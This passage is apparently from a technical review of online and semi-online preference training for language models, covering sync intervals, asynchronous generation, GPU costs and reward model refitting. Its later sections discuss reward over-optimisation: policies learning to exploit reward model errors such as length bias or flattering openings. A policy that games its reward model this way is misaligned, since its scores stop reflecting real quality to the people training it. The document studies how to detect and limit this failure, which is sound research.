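Let $g$ be the time it takes to generate and score the responses for one update, $u$ the time to compute the update, and $c$ the time to copy the weights. If generation and training take turns, $T$ updates take

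$$T(g+u) + \frac{T}{s}\,c$$

If $g$ is 60 seconds, $u$ is 30 and $c$ is 10, each update in strict online training takes 100 seconds, so 100 updates take 10,000 seconds. With $s = 10$, the trainer skips 90 of the 100 copies, but the total falls only to 9,100 seconds. With no copies, it would still be 9,000 seconds.

Now let both groups of GPUs work at once, so that the sampling model writes the responses for the next interval while the trainer uses those from the last one. Each update then takes only as long as the slower of the two stages:

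$$T\max(g,u) + \frac{T}{s}\,c$$

In the middle of a long run, 100 updates now take 7,000 seconds at $s = 1$, 6,100 at $s = 10$ and 6,010 at $s = 100$. Overlap therefore saves 3,000 seconds without any change to the interval. Raising $s$ from 1 to 10 saves another 900 seconds, and raising it to 100 saves only 90 more.

In exchange, the samples become one interval older. Their staleness ranges from $s$ to $2s - 1$ updates, compared with 0 to $s - 1$ when generation and training alternate. At $s = 100$, the oldest sample is 199 updates old.

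A semi-online run can avoid most of this extra staleness. Because the sampling model stays fixed during an interval, the trainer can start on the first batch while the sampling model writes the second batch of the same interval. The sampling model has to wait only at the end, for the last update and the copy. The total is then

$$T\max(g,u) + \frac{T}{s}\big(\min(g,u) + c\big)$$

The table compares the three schedules, with all times in seconds per 100 updates.

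| Schedule | $s = 1$ | $s = 10$ | $s = 100$ | Staleness in updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation and training take turns | 10,000 | 9,100 | 9,010 | 0 to $s-1$ |
| Overlap within each interval | 10,000 | 6,400 | 6,040 | 0 to $s-1$ |
| Overlap with the previous interval | 7,000 | 6,100 | 6,010 | $s$ to $2s-1$ |

Lanchantin and colleagues describe saving time by overlapping work within an interval. This saving depends heavily on the interval's length, because at $s = 1$ there is nothing to overlap. At $s = 10$, a team could save 300 more seconds by overlapping with the previous interval, but every sample would be ten updates older. That looks like a poor trade unless the loss is very tolerant of old samples.

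Once generation and training overlap, dividing the GPUs better can save more than changing the interval. In this example, the training GPUs are busy only about half the time, even with full overlap. If the times came from 32 training GPUs and 8 sampling GPUs, one update would use 960 GPU-seconds of training and 480 of generation. Moving six GPUs from training to sampling would make training take about 37 seconds per update and generation about 34, if speed rises in proportion to the number of GPUs. A hundred updates at $s = 10$ would then take about 3,800 seconds instead of 6,100.

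### What overlap saved in practice

Overlap helps only if the policy still learns from older samples, and Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this first. They trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The sampling model generated $N$ batches at a time, and the trainer made one update on each batch before the next refresh, so $N$ is the sync interval. Each run had 256 updates of 512 examples, so at the longest interval, 64, a run used only four sets of samples.

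With PPO, the final win rate fell as the interval grew, although intervals of 1 and 2 gave similar results. PPO followed the same curve of win rate against distance from the starting model at every interval, so old samples seemed to slow its progress without changing the win rate it reached at a given distance. Online DPO kept much more of its performance at longer intervals and was the only loss that learned a reasonable amount at an interval of 64, but PPO had the best result when every sample was fresh.

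DPO also used two responses per prompt, which might explain its advantage. To check, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a model to imitate the better of two responses, and that method lost performance with old samples too. They suggest that DPO tolerates old samples because it compares a good response with a bad one. These runs are more direct evidence of that tolerance than the 2026 staleness studies, which tested only policy-gradient losses.

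Infrequent refreshing also hurt larger policies less. With 410 million parameters, the runs at intervals of 16 and 32 ended far from the best result, but with 2.8 billion, even the run at 64 ended close to it. Making the reward model larger didn't have this effect.

In the actual asynchronous runs, Noukhovitch and colleagues used the overlap schedule with $s = 1$, so each batch was one update old when the trainer used it. The 2.8-billion-parameter summariser trained about 25% faster than a synchronous run with the same win rate. The table gives the running times for two larger tests, which trained Llama-3.1-8B as a chatbot on eight GPUs and Rho-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on grade-school mathematics with four GPUs. GPT-4o compared the chatbot's answers with human-written ones.

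| Run | Synchronous, minutes | Asynchronous, minutes | Time saved | Score, synchronous and asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, online DPO, main results | 230 | 142 | 38% | 57.2 and 57.2 |
| Chat, online DPO, appendix | 213 | 154 | 28% | 57.2 and 57.2 |
| Chat, PPO | 507 | 446 | 12% | 53.0 and 52.6 |
| Mathematics, online DPO | 218 | 129 | 41% | 52.2 and 52.6 |

The scores barely changed, but the size of the saving on chat is less certain. In the synchronous run, each update took 21 seconds of generation and 33 of training, so overlapping the two perfectly would save 39% of the time. The main results report a 38% saving, almost exactly that limit. But Noukhovitch and colleagues also say that the asynchronous updates actually took 39 seconds, which matches the 28% saving in the appendix. An earlier workshop version, *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning*,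 put the saving at half the running time, which is more than overlap could achieve with these step times.

The overlapped run lost time because Python lets only one thread of a program execute at a time, so the generation and training threads sometimes blocked each other. Copying the weights also made both threads pause. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest refreshing less often to reduce the copying, and their step times give an upper limit on the saving. If the extra six seconds per chat update were all copying, refreshing every 10 updates would cut them to 0.6 seconds and shorten the run by 14%. With overlap, the mathematics runs took 15.1 seconds per update, of which 2.2 were extra, so the same change would save at most 13%. The actual savings must be smaller, because refreshing less often doesn't stop the threads from blocking each other.

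### Waiting for the longest response

Overlapping the two stages alone can at most halve the running time, because the slower stage still has to finish. Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *AReaL* that their system trains up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems on the same number of GPUs, with final performance as good or better. It can exceed the twofold limit because it also removes a delay inside the generation stage.

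In a synchronous system, the model can't update until the longest response in the batch is finished. The *AReaL* slides illustrate this with a batch in which most responses take ten minutes and one takes two hours. A GPU generating only ten-minute responses would be idle for 92% of the two hours.

A longer interval saves more time when some responses take much longer than others. Suppose that 20 of the 60 seconds of generation in the time model are spent waiting for the last few long responses. If the sampling model changes after every update, its GPUs can't start the next batch early, because that batch should come from the new model. If the model stays fixed for ten updates, the GPUs can start new prompts as soon as they have room, and the wait occurs only once per interval. Ten batches then take 420 seconds to generate instead of 600. With overlap, 100 updates take 4,300 seconds at $s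 = 10$, against 7,000 at $s = 1$. This saves 39%, three times as much as when every response takes equally long.

Newer systems try to remove the same wait while still refreshing often. One method interrupts long responses at each refresh and lets the new model finish them, but that model must first process the text written so far. Another starts extra responses and discards the slowest, which are often especially useful for training. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *DORA* that both methods are flawed because they require all the sampling machines to switch to a new policy version together. Their system at Meituan, a Chinese technology company, drops this requirement. They report generation up to 6.2 times as fast when training a model of about 500 billion parameters on thousands of accelerators.

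That figure covers generation only. If generation took 60 of an update's 100 seconds, making it 6.2 times as fast would shorten the update to about 50 seconds, so training would be about twice as fast.

*Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes CadenceRL, a system that keeps one policy version per machine but moves responses between machines. A GPU reads the whole model from memory once to produce one token for every response in its batch, so a larger batch yields more tokens per read. As the short responses finish, the batch shrinks and the GPU produces fewer tokens per second. CadenceRL moves the long responses to other machines and fills the gaps with new, short ones. When the limit on staleness stops it from starting new responses, it gathers the remaining long ones on the machines best suited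 to finish them.

Li, Nie and colleagues generated up to 48% more tokens per second than the strongest alternative they tested, and reduced the time within which 95% of responses finished by up to 64%. Like the results for *AReaL* and *DORA*, these are best cases. The results also start from different baselines, so multiplying them together would be misleading. All of these systems train on somewhat old samples. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that this can destabilise policy-gradient training when a few responses come to dominate the updates.

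### Generation's share of the bill

Generation can take up much of the running time but only a small part of the computing. In the chat runs of Noukhovitch and colleagues, generation took 21 of the 54 seconds in a synchronous update but ran on only one of the eight GPUs. Each update used 21 GPU-seconds for generation and 231 for training, so generation made up about 8% of the computing. In their mathematics runs, it made up about 24%.

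The synchronous chat run occupied eight GPUs for 54 seconds per update, or 432 GPU-seconds, but used only 252 of them. The other 180 were idle, almost nine times as many as the run used to generate text. Overlap reduced the total to 312 GPU-seconds.

These proportions don't apply to models that reason at length. The chat model's answers averaged about 290 tokens, and Lambert points out that generation is a far tighter bottleneck when answers run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens. The choice of hardware for the sampling model then matters more.

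Generation depends mostly on memory bandwidth, which is how fast a processor can read its memory, whereas training depends on raw computing speed. Li, Nie and colleagues list the specifications and hourly prices of three accelerators, which are enough to calculate how much bandwidth and computing speed a dollar buys.

| Accelerator | Price per hour | Memory bandwidth per hourly dollar, GB/s | Computing speed per hourly dollar, TFLOP/s |
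|---|---|---|---|
| BI-V150 | $0.22 | 3,640 | 436 |
| A910X | $0.67 | 2,890 | 467 |
| H800 | $2.00 | 1,675 | 495 |

For the same money, the cheapest accelerator offers more than twice the memory bandwidth of the most expensive one but slightly less computing speed. A team that separates sampling from training could therefore train on H800s and do much of its sampling on cheaper devices. Actual throughput doesn't follow the specifications exactly. The BI-V150 generates faster than the A910X when responses are short but slows down as they get longer, so the better hardware is still preferable for long responses.

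### Generating and training on less

None of these methods reduces the number of responses generated. The simplest way to reduce it is to use each response for more than one update. If the trainer in the time model used every batch twice, an interval of ten updates would need five new batches, and generation and training would each take 300 seconds. With full overlap, 100 updates would take 3,100 seconds instead of 6,100.

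Noukhovitch and colleagues tried several updates per batch on summarisation. The 410-million- and one-billion-parameter models reached a higher win rate from the same number of responses, but moved further from the starting model.

A longer interval could make it possible to reuse responses in the chat runs of Lanchantin and colleagues. At $s = 100$, each prompt would come up about three times per interval, so generating its responses once and reusing them would avoid more than two-thirds of the generation. However, they found this interval too unstable for chat. At $s = 10$, no prompt has to repeat within an interval, so there is nothing to save.

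Responses can also stay in use after a refresh. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) have the sampling model add responses to a buffer while training continues, and they draw training batches from that buffer. They argue that on-policy methods work poorly on a mix of old and new responses, so they use a loss designed for off-policy data. They applied the method to mathematics, preference tuning and automated searches for harmful prompts, on models with up to seven billion parameters.

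If training is the slower stage, a team can use idle sampling GPUs to generate extra responses. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' runs with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, training on three GPUs took twice as long as generation on one. They used the generation GPU's idle time to produce four responses per prompt instead of two, and trained on the best and worst of the four. This roughly doubled the reward gap within a pair, and they reached the same win rate with half as many updates at half the learning rate. Combined with overlapping generation and training, this made the run 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous one, again with more drift from the starting model.

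Training on only two responses per prompt also reduces the computing and memory each update needs. Lanchantin and colleagues cite this as an advantage of DPO, since GRPO has to keep a whole group of responses in memory. On the grade-school problems, Noukhovitch and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt for both online DPO and RLOO, a policy-gradient method that trains on all four. The synchronous runs took 218 minutes with DPO and 385 with RLOO, so DPO saved 43% of the time, slightly more than overlap saved afterwards.

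A team can also choose which prompts to answer. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier selection methods generate responses to every question and then keep the most useful pairs, so they shorten training but don't reduce generation. They also favor pairs with a large gap between the reward model's scores, even if the policy has already learned the preference.

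Their method, DOTA, works in rounds and generates responses for only a small subset of the questions. It measures a pair's value by the size of the gradient it would produce, since a large gradient means the policy hasn't yet learned the preference. Computing every gradient would take too much compute, so DOTA estimates each gradient's size from the policy's own probabilities for the two responses. This takes one pass through the policy and none through the reference model. The reference model can be left out because its effect on the gradient is negligible when the two models are close. The approximation should therefore work best when the reference is refreshed often, and may get worse in a long run with a frozen reference.

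On two datasets and 13 downstream tasks, DOTA cut computation to a third without hurting the trained models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Because it reduces both generation and training, it saves more than a longer interval can without reuse. In the time model, doing a third of the work would shorten even the schedule with no overlap from 9,000 seconds to about 3,000, plus the time for copies. This saving should also combine with the saving from overlap, because generation and training can still overlap when there are fewer questions.

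In *Beyond Online Sampling*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) paraphrase the responses in a fixed dataset to resemble the policy's own output, instead of sampling new answers. A correct answer stays correct when reworded, so the original labels still apply and no separate reward model is needed. On mathematics and conversation, the method matched or exceeded fully online DPO.

Paraphrasing still requires generating text, so the saving depends on how much text a run has to generate. Online DPO may sample eight responses to find one pair, while a paraphraser needs to write at most two. But paraphrasing can't reveal mistakes that only the current policy makes, because every rejected response originally came from another source. DP3O generates no text during training, and it took 42% less training time than iterative DPO.

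### Is fully online training still the expensive option?

Strict online training, in which every update waits for responses from the newest model, is still slow. But letting the samples be one update old removes most of the waiting, and the asynchronous runs of Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that this barely reduces quality. When a program does the labelling and the responses are fairly short, a run that refreshes at every update can be nearly as efficient as a semi-online one. Refreshing every 10 updates would then save 13% in the time model and no more than about 14% in the measured runs. A team in this position would probably gain more by balancing its GPUs or selecting its prompts.

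Refreshing at every update is still slow when people write the labels, or when a few very long responses hold up machines that must all switch model versions together. It may also be slow when sampling and training run in different clusters, because the weights have to be transferred between them. In these cases a longer interval between refreshes reduces the delay, and DPO is the easier loss to use because it tolerates old samples.

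An offline run doesn't always save computing either. It requires generating fewer responses if the preference data already exist or if the trainer uses each pair several times. But in the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, where problems rarely repeated, offline DPO needed about as many responses per update as online DPO and produced a worse model.

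## What problems does refreshing the samples leave in place?

Most semi-online runs refresh the responses but not the reward model that scores them, so with each interval the policy's responses can move further from the text the reward model was trained on. Kim and colleagues assume exact labels in their theorems, but they warn that repeatedly training on one AI annotator's labels can lead to overfitting or degenerate behaviour.

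### How refreshing spreads the reward model's errors

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied the problem by using a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and optimised policies against the smaller ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that the small model's score can keep rising while the large model's score levels off and eventually falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, measures it by the gap between the two scores.

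Refreshing the samples can make the policy learn to exploit a reward model's errors faster, for the same reason that it speeds up real learning. Suppose a reward model always gives its highest score to answers that begin by praising the question, so that any such answer in a set becomes the chosen response. If the starting model writes one response in a thousand this way, 0.8% of sets of eight responses will contain one. If training raises the rate to one in a hundred, 8% of refreshed sets will contain one, and at one in ten, 57% will. In an offline run, the figure stays at 0.8% however much the policy changes.

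Collecting more labels on the starting model's responses wouldn't solve the problem, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly, so fitting it produces the parameters with the smallest error on the responses in its training data. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\phi)$ be the average loss of a reward model with parameters $\phi$ on pairs written by policy $\pi$. If $\phi^\circ$ is the best choice for the starting model's pairs and $\phi^*$ the best choice for the current policy's, then

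$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_{\text{now}}}(\phi^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}_{\pi_{\text{now}}}(\phi^*)$$

The gap between the reward model and the true reward can remain even with unlimited data. In a toy problem with a very small reward model, the true reward rose and then fell as the policy moved to actions that the reward model ranked incorrectly.

### Longer answers, less variety and worse mathematics

In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs, responses grew longer during both online and semi-online training, possibly because the reward model, Athene-RM-8B, tends to give longer answers higher scores. On mathematics, the risk was that responses would collapse to very short answers when the reference model stayed frozen.

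The team dealt with the growth in answer length by choosing each run's checkpoint on length-normalised reward. If the normalisation is a simple division, a checkpoint that averages 3.0 points and 300 tokens beats one that averages 3.6 points and 400 tokens, because 0.010 points per token is more than 0.009. This affects only the choice of checkpoint. Training still uses the raw scores, so the pressure towards longer answers continues throughout the run. The large gains on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, suggest that length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

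The verifier used for mathematics doesn't go out of date, but those runs lost variety in another way. Lanchantin and colleagues tracked the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and near zero when it is almost certain of one. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. Entropy fell sharply in every mathematics regime except offline DPO, and it fell less in the chat runs.

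The offline result may be an artefact of the measurement. Lanchantin and colleagues computed entropy on the training responses, which in an offline run all come from the starting model. The trained policy may have lost just as much entropy without affecting the curve. Settling this would require sampling new responses from the offline model after training.

Low entropy can also reduce the number of preference pairs, because eight near-identical solutions rarely include both a right and a wrong answer. Lanchantin and colleagues tried adding an entropy bonus to the loss, with coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.0005, but found it hard to keep entropy stable.

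The chat reward also damaged a skill that it didn't measure. The table shows the results of fully online DPO runs that trained on mathematics and chat prompts separately, one after the other, or together.

| Training | Math500 | AMC23 | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 23.7 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 50.4 |
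| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 61.2 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 62.3 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 57.1 |

Chat training after mathematics training erased the earlier gain and left the model worse at mathematics than before any training. When chat training came first, most of the mathematical skill returned and the Arena-Hard score also rose. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that a verifier helps on chat benchmarks because they include some mathematics and programming questions.

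These results don't show whether the reward model favoured bad mathematical answers or the policy lost a skill it wasn't being trained on. In either case, the policy needs some training signal on mathematics, which newer chat samples scored by the same reward model wouldn't provide.

### Online training with a weak labeller

A poor reward model can make online training worse than offline training, as in the runs where Zhang and colleagues flipped labels. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter language model on 30% of a human-labelled dataset and used it to label pairs for a larger model. In tests on several datasets, labellers of this size matched the human label on only 61% to 64% of pairs.

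Their method, CW-DPO, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the labeller's confidence,

$$\mathcal{C} = 2\sigma(\Delta) - 1$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10 and a gap of 3 gives 0.91, so doubtful labels have little effect.

The table compares runs on Qwen2.5-3B with and without these weights. The score is the percentage of prompts on which a separate evaluation model rated the trained model's answer above the one it gave before preference training, so a score of 50 means no improvement.

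| Labeller and training | Helpfulness and harmlessness | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labeller, offline, plain DPO | 63.3 | 56.1 |
| Weak labeller, offline, CW-DPO | 73.3 | 62.7 |
| Weak labeller, online, plain DPO | 56.3 | 44.1 |
| Weak labeller, online, CW-DPO | 55.1 | 46.2 |
| Separate reward model, online, plain DPO | 85.3 | 66.9 |

Switching CW-DPO from offline to online lowered its score by 18.2 points on the first dataset and 16.5 on the second. On TL;DR, both online runs with the weak labeller scored below 50, so training made the model worse. Confidence weights added 10.0 and 6.6 points offline but made little difference online, perhaps because the size of the score gap no longer indicated which labels were reliable.

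The paper's direct comparison of online and offline CW-DPO shows smaller gaps because it lists offline scores of 61.3 and 56.6. These scores are probably a copying error, since they match the main results for a different model, OPT-13B. With either set of numbers, offline training scores at least 6 points higher.

Afzali and colleagues blame distribution shift, since the reward model that labels the answers learned from a fixed dataset and the policy's answers look different. In a plot of text embeddings, the policy's answers occupied a different region from the dataset's. The paper proposes continually updating the reward model as the policy changes, but leaves this to future work.

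In their own results, online DPO reached 85.3 with the separate reward model, which also has about half a billion parameters and also came from outside the training loop. So neither the labeller's small size nor its lack of updates can fully explain the failure. The quality of its training probably matters as well. They didn't test their explanation by refitting the weak labeller on the policy's new answers.

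### Retraining the reward model

The most direct remedy is the older practice of collecting new human comparisons of the current policy's responses and refitting the reward model, but each update then needs its own round of labelling.

Some newer systems try to update the reward model with less computation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a method that leaves most of the reward model unchanged and, in every round, trains a small added component that takes the policy's internal activations as input. *LLM-Auction* (2025) applies the idea to advertising, where users supply the labels. In each cycle, the system freezes the policy, collects user feedback on its responses, refits the reward model and then trains the policy with the new scores.

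Updating the reward model helps only if the update adds new information. Ackermann and colleagues tested an earlier method that samples responses from the current policy, gives them synthetic labels and retrains the reward model on them. It did worse than a fixed reward model in three of four comparisons. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a summarisation win rate of 72.8% with this method and 80.5% with PPO and a fixed reward model. They had to reimplement the method, so the original might have done better.

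Ackermann and colleagues' method refits the reward model on the old human labels, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write than the starting model was. In principle, this makes the reward model as accurate as possible on the responses the policy writes now. But the method's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with roughly the square root of the number of labels. Weights of up to 10 could therefore require 100 times as many labels for the same guarantee.

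On TL;DR summaries, three rounds of this method raised the average win rate of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. When GPT-4.1 nano did the labelling and judging, the win rates were 70.4% for this method and 57.0% for PPO.

The new weights may have contributed little to this gain. To limit the variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 21,000 into 1.01. The refitted reward model therefore trained on almost the same data as the first. Each round also moved the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy. In a separate test with one run per setting, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three.

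One of the few published experiments to vary how often the reward model is refitted compared intervals of 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 training samples, using PPO. The longest interval gave the best final score and the best score at a given distance from the starting model. The researchers' explanation is that PPO's value network, which estimates the expected reward, restarts after each refit and is inaccurate at first. DPO has no value network, so the result may not apply to semi-online DPO.

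Refitting on the policy's responses can also reinforce the errors it should correct, according to Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. Ordinary training treats the current reward model as fixed, although the responses that the policy writes now will shape the next one. They derive the reward that would take this effect into account:

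$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\ \mathcal{I}(x,y) \big\rangle$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the current reward model. The influence $\mathcal{I}(x,y)$ is how its parameters would change if response $y$ had slightly more weight in its training data, and $\bar g$ is the direction in which such changes raise the policy's average score.

In an extreme case, a reward model can only give every response the same score. Refitting it by least squares sets that score to the average true quality of the policy's responses. Ordinary training learns nothing from a score that is the same for every response. But writing more good responses would raise the score at the next refit, and the second term captures this effect. It equals the response's true quality minus the average, so adding it to the score gives exactly the true quality.

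Standard iterative training omits the second term, so the policy can move towards poor responses that the reward model scores too highly, which then fill the next training set. In small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true quality. Gauthier and colleagues add an approximation of the missing term to the policy's objective, and report better-aligned answers from Llama-3.2-1B than with standard iterative training. Their analysis assumes that the reward model nearly converges between policy updates, so it may not apply to a reward model that gets only a few gradient steps per round.

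### Remedies that leave the reward model fixed

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. If the models make different mistakes, a response that exploits one of them will get a lower score from the others. Ackermann and colleagues cite three studies in which ensembles improved the trained policy. One of them, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), concludes that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Models trained on the same responses are likely to share some blind spots, and fresh samples would still lead the policy to exploit them.

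A length penalty targets one known error, a reward model's bias toward longer responses. If the model adds 0.4 points for every 100 extra tokens regardless of quality, subtracting 0.004 points per token cancels the bias. Lanchantin and colleagues mention putting a penalty in the loss but chose checkpoint selection because it was simpler, so their runs don't show how well a penalty would work. They found that dividing the GRPO loss by response length made training less stable, and suggest that the division may favour short answers. A length penalty that is too strong could also favour short answers.

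Early stopping limits how long a policy can exploit errors. Ackermann and colleagues found that offline DPO got worse with longer training on summaries, so they reported its score after 100,000 samples, a third of the length of their PPO runs. Stopping early works only if the team can tell when quality starts to fall, and the score from the reward model used in training may still be rising at that point. A second judge, such as human raters or a reward model not used in training, is safer. Lanchantin and colleagues had no such judge for choosing checkpoints in their chat runs.

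Another option is to tune the strength of the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues did this for PPO and got a better result, but their full method worked better.

### What a longer interval might change

A longer sync interval should slow over-optimisation, because the policy has fewer chances to collect new examples of the responses that the reward model overrates. In the example of answers that begin with praise, a run with $s = 100$ collects new ones a tenth as often as a run with $s = 10$. But the delay may bring no lasting benefit. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' PPO runs, longer intervals slowed training without changing the win rate at a given distance from the starting model. If over-optimisation follows the same pattern, a team could get the same protection by using a short interval and stopping earlier. The interval should matter more when the reference model moves with the samples,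 because each reset lets the reward model's errors build up further.

Refreshing the samples too rarely is also a risk. When the policy picks up bad habits during training, fresh samples let the reward model give some of them low scores. With a long interval, the trainer keeps using pairs written before those habits appeared, so nothing in the data corrects them until the next refresh. This may partly explain why $s = 100$ was unstable on chat prompts.

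The experiments don't show which effect is larger. Lanchantin and colleagues report that answers grew longer in both online and semi-online chat runs, but don't give the growth rate at each interval. On mathematics, entropy collapsed in the semi-online runs as well as the online ones, even with samples refreshed every 100 updates. Lanchantin and colleagues measured the loss of mathematical skill from chat training only at $s = 1$, and Afzali and colleagues compared online training only with offline training. Ackermann and colleagues varied how often they refit the reward model, but always trained on responses from a nearly current policy. None of these experiments varies the sample interval and the reward model's interval together, so they can't show whether a team that refreshes its samples less often can also refit its reward model less often.
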